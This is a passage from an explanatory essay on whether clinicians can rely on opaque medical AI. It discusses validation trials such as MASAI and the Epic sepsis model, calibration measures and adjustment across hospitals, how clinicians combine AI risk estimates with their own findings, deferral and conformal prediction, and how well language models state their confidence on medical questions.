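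The philosopher Alex John London gave a well-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London's examples are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium, which they have used to steady patients' moods for half a century and still cannot fully explain. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with London and quote the argument's most famous line, that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice". London makes an exception where there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

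In a passage that Holm quotes from *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam ask for validation in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not fare disproportionately badly. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an output because a reliable process produced it, but that this alone does not justify acting on it. In *Believing in Black Boxes* (2022), McCoy and colleagues compare the demand for explanations to reasoning from biological mechanisms, which evidence-based medicine generally trusts less than trials.

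These writers do not all mean the same thing by validation. A system can be accurate on past records without improving patients' outcomes, so an argument that works for systems shown to improve outcomes may not work for systems that have only a good AUC.

### What doctors ask of a drug they cannot explain

Doctors do prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Wang and colleagues add penicillin and paracetamol to London's list. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) notes that widely used drugs have sometimes turned out to work differently from how researchers first thought.

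But doctors also rely on checks made after a drug is approved, because trials can miss harms. Studies before approval generally include no more than 3,000 people, according to Balendran and colleagues, and leave out many of the patients who will later take the drug. A trial of that size has about a three in four chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. After approval, patients, clinicians and manufacturers can all report suspected harms to shared databases, and manufacturers submit regular safety reports. Regulators and manufacturers recall more than 1,300 drugs in an average year. A doctor who suspects that a drug is harming a patient can also stop it and see whether the problem goes away.

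Balendran and colleagues find that software has little of this. Automatic logs record each step a system took but may leave out what was happening in the clinic at the time, and a physician who notices an error may have no effective way to report it. One advantage of software over drugs is that investigators can rerun the same case, changing one component at a time until they find the cause. To do so, they need a report that includes the software version, the equipment and how the hospital prepared the data. The history of aspirin therefore supports using an opaque system that somebody continues to monitor, but gives little support for installing one and relying on the original trial from then on.

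Some defenders of opaque systems also argue that human judgement is opaque, because people are often mistaken about why they reached a decision. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ban opaque software outright. But if a colleague is worried about the man with the chest infection, the emergency physician can ask the colleague whether he has seen the patient's latest oxygen reading. He can usually tell her, even though his account of his own reasoning may be unreliable.

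### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that researchers can test an opaque system as they would a drug comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The trial used Transpara, a commercial program that scores each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. Transpara is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so a radiologist cannot follow its calculation.

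Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read by radiologists working with or without the software. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which was the standard practice. In the other group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software had scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it had scored 10. These radiologists also used the software to help them spot cancers.

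The detection rates below come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The other figures come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
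| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The number of cancers found at screening can mislead, because a program could raise it by picking up tumours that would never have caused trouble. If the program also missed dangerous tumours, more women would later be diagnosed with interval cancers.

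The researchers decided in advance that the software would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The software passed narrowly, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Chance could easily explain the lower rate (p = 0.41), although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The same caution applies to the finding that fewer of the interval cancers in the software group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which Gommers and colleagues present only as a description.

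The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here means the share of all cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the software group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without the software. Finding them early may save lives later, or some of them may never have needed treatment. Longer follow-up would be needed to find out.

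MASAI nevertheless strongly supports the second premise. In this large randomised trial, clinicians using an opaque system did at least about as well as clinicians without it, on a measure close to what patients care about, and with much less work. Two features of the trial limit how far its result applies to other systems. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so no woman was sent home on the basis of a low score alone. And when the software marked an area, the radiologist could look at that area and judge for herself, even without knowing how the software had reached its answer. The emergency physician cannot check the 30% by looking at the patient more closely, because the predicted event has not happened yet.

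### Versions and hospitals

Patients respond differently to a drug, but because every tablet contains the same substance, doctors can learn over the years who responds badly. This is harder with software, which changes while they are learning.

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1, which has a different internal design and more training data, became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final report. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The new version was better overall. It gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one. But 11 of the cancers that the old version had scored 10 fell below 10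 with the new one, including three that both radiologists had considered suspicious. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it. The new version also gave a 10 to 963 women whom radiologists had recalled for tests that found no cancer, compared with 774 for the old one.

In MASAI, a second radiologist read the mammograms that scored 10, so the update would change which women got a second reading. The results might well be better than in the trial, as Larsen and colleagues suggest, but nobody has measured that. Their study used past mammograms, all from one manufacturer's machines, so it also cannot show how either version would perform on another manufacturer's images.

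Moving a system to a different hospital can matter even more. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had claimed and not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. At the alert level they used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag about 180 patients, including only about 23 of those 70.

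According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a better explanation for the gap. In it, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. Epic had validated its model against a definition that, in the researchers' view, was not the one that matters to patients.

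Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in published tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A reliable warning would be especially useful in those hospitals.

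The second version is more accurate, but it also depends on local routines. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores in the first hour if no blood count has come back. In a 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory therefore gets less benefit from the same software.

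Defenders of validation are largely right that testing exposed the first version's failings, and that hospitals went wrong by installing it before anyone had tested it independently. But the secret model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, so it was partly repeating what doctors already suspected. Anyone who had seen the list of inputs could have raised that problem in 2018, without waiting three years for a test on 38,455 hospital stays. Test results can also be slow to change practice. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, three years after Epic released the second.

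### How many systems have had such a trial

The second premise is only that researchers can test opaque systems as they test drugs. The conclusion applies to the systems clinicians use only if somebody has tested them this way. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had been tested in a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

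The count of three depends heavily on the researchers' method. They collected trial registrations from links in the FDA's summaries of the devices, some of which they could not open in full, and ran an automated search for published outcome studies. They did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They counted only each trial's primary endpoint, and they treated sensitivity, specificity and similar measures as surrogates for patient outcomes.

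The count appears to omit MASAI, even though Transpara has FDA clearance. MASAI took place only in Sweden, and the count lists no trial run in a single country other than the United States, though the location of one trial is unknown. Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues had found MASAI, they might have classed interval cancers as a measure of accuracy. The figure of three is therefore best read as a minimum, but a number ten times higher would still be only about 2% of the devices. The count also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it does not show that AI devices are unusual in this respect.

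In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) searched for published trials and found 86, dating from 2018 to November 2023, in which AI had affected the care of real patients. Of these, 58 compared clinicians who had AI assistance with clinicians who did not, and the assisted clinicians did significantly better on the main measure in 46. These results are encouraging, but more than half of the 86 trials mainly measured how well clinicians detected or diagnosed something, 63% took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients. Han and colleagues also think trials with disappointing results probably went unpublished. Thirty-seven of the trials were in gastroenterology, where most of the programs help doctors spot abnormalities on live video and the doctor can look at what the program has flagged,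 as in MASAI.

Few devices have outcome trials, partly because the FDA seldom requires them. Most AI devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker of a new drug, by contrast, has to provide clinical trials. A developer who runs a long trial also risks finishing with evidence about an outdated version. The comparison with drugs is therefore a good argument for testing opaque systems, though most of them reached the clinic without the trials a new drug would need.

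### From the average to one patient

A trial can show that patients do better on average when clinicians use a system, but the emergency physician is treating one man. Anyone who defends the third premise, that she does not also need to know how the system works, has to account for this difference.

Drug trials report averages too, but with many drugs a doctor can watch how the patient responds. If his blood pressure has not come down after a month, she can change the tablet. She can't check a single risk estimate this way, because a 30% risk is consistent with the patient either staying well or getting worse. She can learn whether the system's estimates are good only by comparing them with the outcomes of many patients.

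A physician may know something that makes her patient different from those in the trial, such as how well he has responded to oxygen, and she cannot tell whether the system's estimate allows for it. Researchers could report results separately for treated patients, but no trial is large enough to do this for every fact a physician might know. A good average result can also hide groups for whom the system works badly.

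A physician's gaps in knowledge do not make the estimate unsafe to use. If clinicians in a trial had the same gaps and their patients still did better, then using the system with those gaps was an improvement. But the physician still has difficulty deciding when to depart from the system's advice. A trial's overall result reflects all such decisions, good and bad, so she cannot use it to tell which were good.

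Against the Validation View, Holm argues that validation is not enough for decisions that doctor and patient make together. In an example Holm takes from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and list the side effects, but cannot tell her why this operation should work better than the alternatives. Holm still allows that a doctor may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because it has proved reliable.

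This is mainly an argument about what doctors owe their patients. It also bears on safety, because the treatment that is best on average can be wrong for a woman who would accept a lower chance of a cure to avoid it. A good explanation might reveal this conflict, but a doctor might also discover it by asking her what she wants.

The Explanation View also depends on explanations good enough to rely on, and those added to opaque models often describe the models badly. Holm answers that simplified accounts can still explain, as the ideal gas law does although no real gas obeys it exactly. But physicists know when the gas law fails and by how much. Holm accepts that explanations of AI systems do not yet meet the standard of such well-tested scientific models.

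### Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's reply

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits, and they do not want to ban them. They object that London's argument assumes a more accurate system must be better for patients. A system helps patients only through what clinicians do with its output. If clinicians use a readable system better, patients may do better with it even though it is less accurate, and a blanket preference for the more accurate system could then be the lethal prejudice.

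Hatherley and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking this could happen. One is that clinicians do not always want maximum accuracy. In interviews they cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out areas worth a closer look, because the pathologists would judge those areas themselves. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is most common among experts in the field and among people who have seen the system make a mistake or who find it opaque.

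A less accurate system could help more patients if clinicians act on its warnings more often. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 will deteriorate. An opaque system flags 40 of them and a readable one flags 36. If clinicians act on 60% of the opaque system's correct warnings, 24 patients get help in time. If they act on 80% of the readable system's, about 29 do. With the opaque system's rate at 60%, the readable system helps more patients if clinicians act on more than two-thirds of its correct warnings.

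False alarms could cancel out the benefit. Suppose each system also flags 95 patients who would have stayed well. If reasons make every warning more convincing, clinicians might act on 80% of these false alarms too, instead of 60%, and 19 more patients would get treatment or monitoring they did not need. Reasons help most if they lead clinicians to accept more correct warnings and fewer wrong ones.

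Hatherley and colleagues draw mostly on interviews and on research into how people react to algorithms, and they claim only that readable systems "may" produce better outcomes in some cases. When they wrote, they could also point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems had benefited patients. MASAI has since weakened that point for mammography, because radiologists using an opaque program found more cancers with less work. The point still applies to Epic's sepsis model. Wong and colleagues showed that the second version predicts sepsis better than the first at all four health systems, but their study was not designed to show whether fewer patients die. If Rudin is right that readable models need not be less accurate on tables of patient data, hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and readability when they work with such data.

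London and his critics disagree less than they seem to. London would accept a less accurate model given concrete assurance that it brings patients other benefits, and Hatherley and colleagues think that better use by clinicians is such a benefit. Researchers could settle the matter for a given task with a randomised trial of four groups of clinicians. One group would work alone, one would use the more accurate opaque system, and two would use the readable system, one with its reasons shown and one with only its score. Comparing the opaque system with the readable one, reasons included, would show which was better for patients. Comparing the two readable groups would show whether the reasons had made the difference, since both would use the same model.

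The researchers would have to record separately how often clinicians followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, because a single agreement rate would combine the two. They would also have to record what happened to the patients, including how many were treated needlessly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the example, 29 patients in every 1,000 helped in time instead of 24, they would need roughly 15,000 patients in each group, less than a third as many as MASAI had.

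## Calibration: whether the stated risk matches what happens

Few hospitals could run a trial of that size, but any hospital that records outcomes can check whether the stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. Suppose a system gives 200 patients a risk of 20%. If that risk is accurate, about 40 should have the outcome. If only 20 do, the observed rate is 10%, half the stated risk.

Suppose also that a clinician gives a treatment with unpleasant side effects to patients whose risk is above 15%. At 15%, she would treat 85 patients needlessly for every 15 who needed it, or between five and six for each one, and she has decided that this is the most she can justify. Because the system puts their risk at 20%, she treats all 200 patients, but 180 of them do not need it. That is nine needless treatments for each useful one, so by her own rule she should have treated none of them.

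She could not have seen this problem from the system's AUC, which measures only how well the system ranks patients. Halving every risk the system gave would move a patient at 40% to 20% and a patient at 20% to 10%, but the first would still rank above the second. The AUC would therefore stay the same, even though the number of patients above her 15% line could fall sharply.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. In a test on 2 million British patients, their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206, so a health service that chose NICE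 Framingham for its slightly higher AUC would treat nearly twice as many men.

### Measures of calibration

The simplest check is average calibration, which compares the average stated risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. If the average stated risk is 8% but only 5% of patients deteriorate, the system overestimates risk. This check can miss errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest.

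The calibration slope, which is ideally 1, detects that pattern. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too spread out, with high risks too high and low risks too low. This often happens when a model has learned random quirks of its training data. The slope works on log-odds, where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. If a model gives one patient a 50% risk and another a 10% risk, their odds are 1 and 1/9, a ninefold difference. With a slope of 0.63, the real odds differ only about fourfold.

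A calibration curve plots the stated risk along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side, so a well-calibrated system's curve follows the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a system can have a good average and a good slope while its curve strays from the diagonal. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise curve. In a hospital where 5% of patients deteriorate, that means following about 4,000 patients.

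The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each patient, the analyst counts the outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the stated risk, and squares the result. The score is the average over all patients, and lower is better. For the 200 patients given a 20% risk, the 20 who had the outcome contribute 0.64 each and the other 180 contribute 0.04 each, which averages 0.10. If the system had given them all a 10% risk, the score would have been 0.09.

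Correcting the risk improves the score so little because the system still gives all 200 patients the same figure. Although the corrected system would be perfectly calibrated for this group, it would be useless for deciding which patients to treat. A system that gave the 20 patients who have the outcome a risk of 100%, and everyone else a risk of zero, would score 0. Brier scores are also hard to compare between settings, because low scores are easier to achieve when the outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have the outcome, giving everyone a risk of zero scores 0.01.

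### Moving to a hospital with fewer sick patients

Calibration often fails when a system moves to a place with a different prevalence, meaning a different share of patients who have the condition or outcome. If patients with the outcome look the same in both places, and so do patients without it, a simple formula gives the correct risk:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

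Suppose developers built the emergency physician's system in a hospital where 20% of patients deteriorated, but only 5% do in hers. The 30% on her screen corresponds to odds of 0.43. The prevalence odds are 0.25 in the old hospital and 0.053 in hers, so she should multiply 0.43 by 0.053/0.25, or 0.21. This gives odds of 0.09, a risk of about 8%. The readings from the man with the chest infection imply a lower risk in her hospital because fewer patients there deteriorate.

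The formula works only if nothing besides prevalence differs. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with odds on average about 2.8 times what they should have been and a calibration slope of 0.63. A hospital that applied the formula there without checking its own outcomes would have made the error worse, because the formula would have multiplied the stated odds by about 1.75 to account for the higher prevalence.

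Van Calster and colleagues cite several reviews which found that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that calibration is still the performance measure most often missing from studies of machine learning models, even those that claim external validation. Part of the reason may be that developers can easily miss poor calibration when they test a model on patients from the population they built it on, because the average predicted risk then matches the overall event rate almost automatically. The mismatch appears in other hospitals, or in the same hospital after referrals or treatments change.

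A hospital can correct much of this without seeing inside the system. It needs the risks the system predicted for the hospital's past patients and those patients' outcomes. It can then add a constant to all the log-odds to correct the average, and multiply them by a positive constant to correct the slope. These steps don't change how the system ranks patients, so they cannot fix a poor ranking. Van Calster and colleagues report that the Innsbruck model improved after researchers re-estimated the weight of each variable, but a hospital cannot do that if the vendor keeps the model secret.

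### Subgroups and the wrong target

A risk of 30% can be right for a group as a whole but wrong for every subgroup the physician can distinguish within it. Suppose a system gives 100 patients a risk of 30% and 30 of them deteriorate, so it is perfectly calibrated for the group. Fifty of them had already responded to oxygen, like the man with the chest infection, and 8 of those (16%) deteriorate, compared with 22 (44%) of the 50 who had not responded. If the system doesn't account for the response to oxygen, the physician has good reason to estimate this man's risk at below 30%, although she can't work out how far below from calibration figures alone.

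Van Calster and colleagues define strong calibration as the stated risk being right for every combination of the model's variables, and they regard it as utopian. A hospital can still check the groups it is most worried about. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports on whether a model already in use in the Mount Sinai Health System in New York had stayed calibrated for different groups of patients. Only a few earlier studies had assessed models after deployment. Each group needs enough patients with the outcome for a meaningful comparison, so rare combinations of age, illness and treatment will go unchecked.

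A system can also be well calibrated for the wrong outcome. The best-known case is an American program for choosing patients to receive extra help with complex health needs, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The program used a patient's predicted cost of care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Its cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker at any given score, and fewer of them qualified for help than their health warranted. Finding this required knowing what the program predicted and comparing its scores with a direct measure of illness, because a calibration curve for cost would not have shown it. A vendor can disclose what a model predicts while keeping the rest of the model secret.

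### Combining the system's risk with one's own findings

Even a well-calibrated risk for the right outcome is hard to use when the physician has evidence of her own. She may combine findings using likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more common a finding is in patients who have the outcome than in those who do not. Suppose 10% of patients like this man deteriorate, and a low oxygen reading has a likelihood ratio of 4. The starting odds are 1/9, and multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4/9, or a risk of 31%.

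If the system has already used the oxygen reading, its estimate of 31% includes that evidence. A physician who sees the estimate, notices the low oxygen and multiplies the odds by 4 again will count the same evidence twice and reach odds of 16/9, or 64%. She could just as easily make the opposite mistake and leave out a finding because she wrongly assumes the system used it.

A list of the system's inputs, with the time of each reading, would prevent the simplest versions of both mistakes, even if the calculation stayed secret. It would not deal with partial overlap between readings. If the system used the man's breathing rate but not his oxygen, the oxygen reading would still raise the odds, but by less than a factor of 4, because patients with low oxygen tend to breathe fast. Among patients with the same breathing rate, its likelihood ratio might be 1.5, which would raise her estimate from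 31% to 40%. To make that adjustment she would need to know this second ratio, which hardly anyone does.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability that each abnormality was present. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, mostly at least two weeks apart. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, so they could not detect mistakes the specialists shared.

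The AI matched the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal reader who combined its predictions with a radiologist's judgement would have reached 0.88. But showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their performance on average, whereas showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Their estimates did move about 18% closer to the AI's. They did better when the AI gave a probability near zero and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range, and the two effects cancelled out.

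Agarwal and colleagues modelled a radiologist's final log-odds as a weighted sum of her own log-odds and the evidence from the AI. Ideally, both weights would be 1, and the AI's evidence would count only for what it adds to her own. The estimated weights were 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading and 0.26 for the AI, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by about 1.4. The model also fitted best with the AI's evidence counted as independent of the radiologist's, although both came from the same X-ray.

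Underweighting the AI would not by itself have made the radiologists less accurate, because moving an estimate slightly in the right direction still improves it. Ignoring the overlap can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain abnormality, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI gives 25%. Because this is higher than 15%, she takes it as further evidence of the abnormality and raises her estimate. But if the AI usually gives 50% for X-rays with a shadow like this one, 25% is a reason to lower it. Agarwal and colleagues classed 22.5% of the readings as cases of this kind, and in these the radiologists did worse with the AI than without it.

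The radiologists had only brief training with the AI, including 50 example cases, and received no feedback from patients' later care. Radiologists might use such tools better with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned how much to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking it carefully; the agreement rate is consistent with both. Patient mortality did not change.

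How well clinicians judge their own certainty may also matter. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on the 227 radiologists, using a wider set of 15 findings. He compared each radiologist's average confidence without the AI with how often they were right. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point of accuracy for each standard deviation in calibration. This effect is small, but the average gain from the AI was also only about half a point. The result is fragile, since it narrowly missed statistical significance when Martin gave each radiologist equal weight and was much weaker with a different measure of calibration.

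### Abstaining, deferring and giving a list

If clinicians combine their judgement with a system's so poorly, one solution is to use only one of the two for some patients. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI, a radiologist or both should read each X-ray, given the AI's probability, the radiologists' actual behaviour and the cost of their time. The best policy seldom used both, and gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's output.

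A milder version is abstention, in which the system gives no answer when it is too uncertain. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that medical models should estimate their uncertainty about each patient and be able to abstain. This uncertainty is different from the risk itself. A 30% risk leaves the patient's outcome uncertain either way, but the estimate is more reliable when it is based on thousands of similar patients than on ten. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (2026) describes a hospital where researchers had built a model for a rare group of chest tumours from over ten years of scans. The radiologists asked how sure they could be about a new patient when there were no more scans to learn from.

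Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. If it abstains on the 200 scans where its confidence is lowest, and 60 of the errors are among them, it will be right on 760 of the remaining 800, or 95%. It also withholds 140 correct answers. Using such a test, developers can choose a confidence cut-off that meets a target error rate among the answered cases. The target will hold in practice only if new patients resemble the test patients and the system's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. An unfamiliar kind of scan can still produce a confident wrong answer. The 200 withheld cases are likely to be difficult for clinicians too, so the overall result depends on how well they read them.

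*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, describes CoDoC, a system that takes clinicians' performance into account when deciding which cases to defer to them. CoDoC learns from past cases, using the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct diagnosis. It finds the ranges of scores in which the AI was right more often than the clinicians, accepts the AI's answer in those ranges, and sends the other cases to clinicians. It needs only the score from the AI, so it works with an opaque model. On past cases from a British breast screening programme, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers.

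Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, describes the setting of this research as hypothetical. The rule depends on the AI and the clinicians continuing to perform as they did in the past. A software update could change the AI's scores, and clinicians might start to read cases differently if they know they see only the ones the AI could not settle. A hospital would have to recheck the rule after each such change.

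Conformal prediction gives a list of diagnoses instead of just one, with a mathematical guarantee that the list contains the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The hospital takes, for example, 999 past patients with known diagnoses who were not used to train the model. For each patient, it calculates a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 900th as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, a new patient's list includes every diagnosis the model considers at least 15% likely. A patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 12% for a blood clot would get a list of pneumonia and heart failure.

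If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, his surprise score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee holds even if the model is opaque or badly calibrated, although a poor model will give long lists.

However, the 90% is an average over all patients. If blood clots were rare, the method could meet the guarantee while listing the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with pneumonia but only 40% of those with clots. A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis or group of patients if it has enough past cases of each. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new patients differ from the old ones, just as calibration can fail when prevalence changes. The method offers the emergency physician little because her question has only two possible answers. With a cut-off of 0.85, a risk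 of 30% would put both "will deteriorate" and "will not deteriorate" on the list.

### How well language models state their confidence

A clinician can ask a language model how sure it is and get a number. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested these numbers on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. Six models answered each question and then rated their certainty from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. The average of these gaps is the expected calibration error.

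| Model | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the second worst calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average error of 0.041 for questions on skin disease and 0.141 for those on social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. The ranking is less informative than the spread, because chance alone would produce a gap of at least about 0.02 with 100 questions per specialty, and the developers have since released newer models.

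A model with 80% stated confidence that is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 0.10 because its confidence is too low. An error of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply a confidently wrong recommendation in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues suggest it does. A model with 90% stated confidence in every answer that was right nine times in ten would have an error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a clinician decide which answers to check.

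Researchers have looked for a better measure of a model's confidence than the number it states. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can read the probability of the answer it chose. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared this probability with stated confidence on 2,487 American exam questions. The answer's probability gave a better (lower) Brier score for every model, but GPT-4o improved only from 0.10 to 0.09, and weaker models still scored poorly, as high as 0.35. GPT-4o was one of the better-calibrated models in this study and the worst in the one by Boie and colleagues, which suggests that a calibration result for one set of questions and models may not carry over to another.

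Another approach is to ask the same question many times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) tested this on clinical problems that the models handled badly. Even the best models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident, since a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. The prompt can also change a model's confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (2026), models read descriptions of epileptic seizures and estimated where in the brain they began. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the models' average confidence by about 14%, and adding an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%, but highly confident answers could still be wrong.

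Most of these tests used questions with one agreed answer, whereas clinicians often ask about a patient whose diagnosis nobody knows yet. Clinicians may also read more into a confidence figure than it supports. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 22 of those 53, some formats increased clinicians' mental effort or led them to rely too much on the system because they inferred more certainty than the system warranted. A hospital that wants to show staff a language model's confidence would therefore need to compare the figures with its own patients' eventual diagnoses in each specialty, and check whether staff who see a low figure re-examine the case.

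## How error analysis finds where a system fails

A system can be well calibrated for a hospital's patients as a whole and still go badly wrong with one kind of patient. Error analysis, the systematic study of a system's wrong outputs, can identify which kind. A hospital that knows where its software fails can have a clinician check those cases first, or not use the software for them, even if nobody there can follow the calculation.

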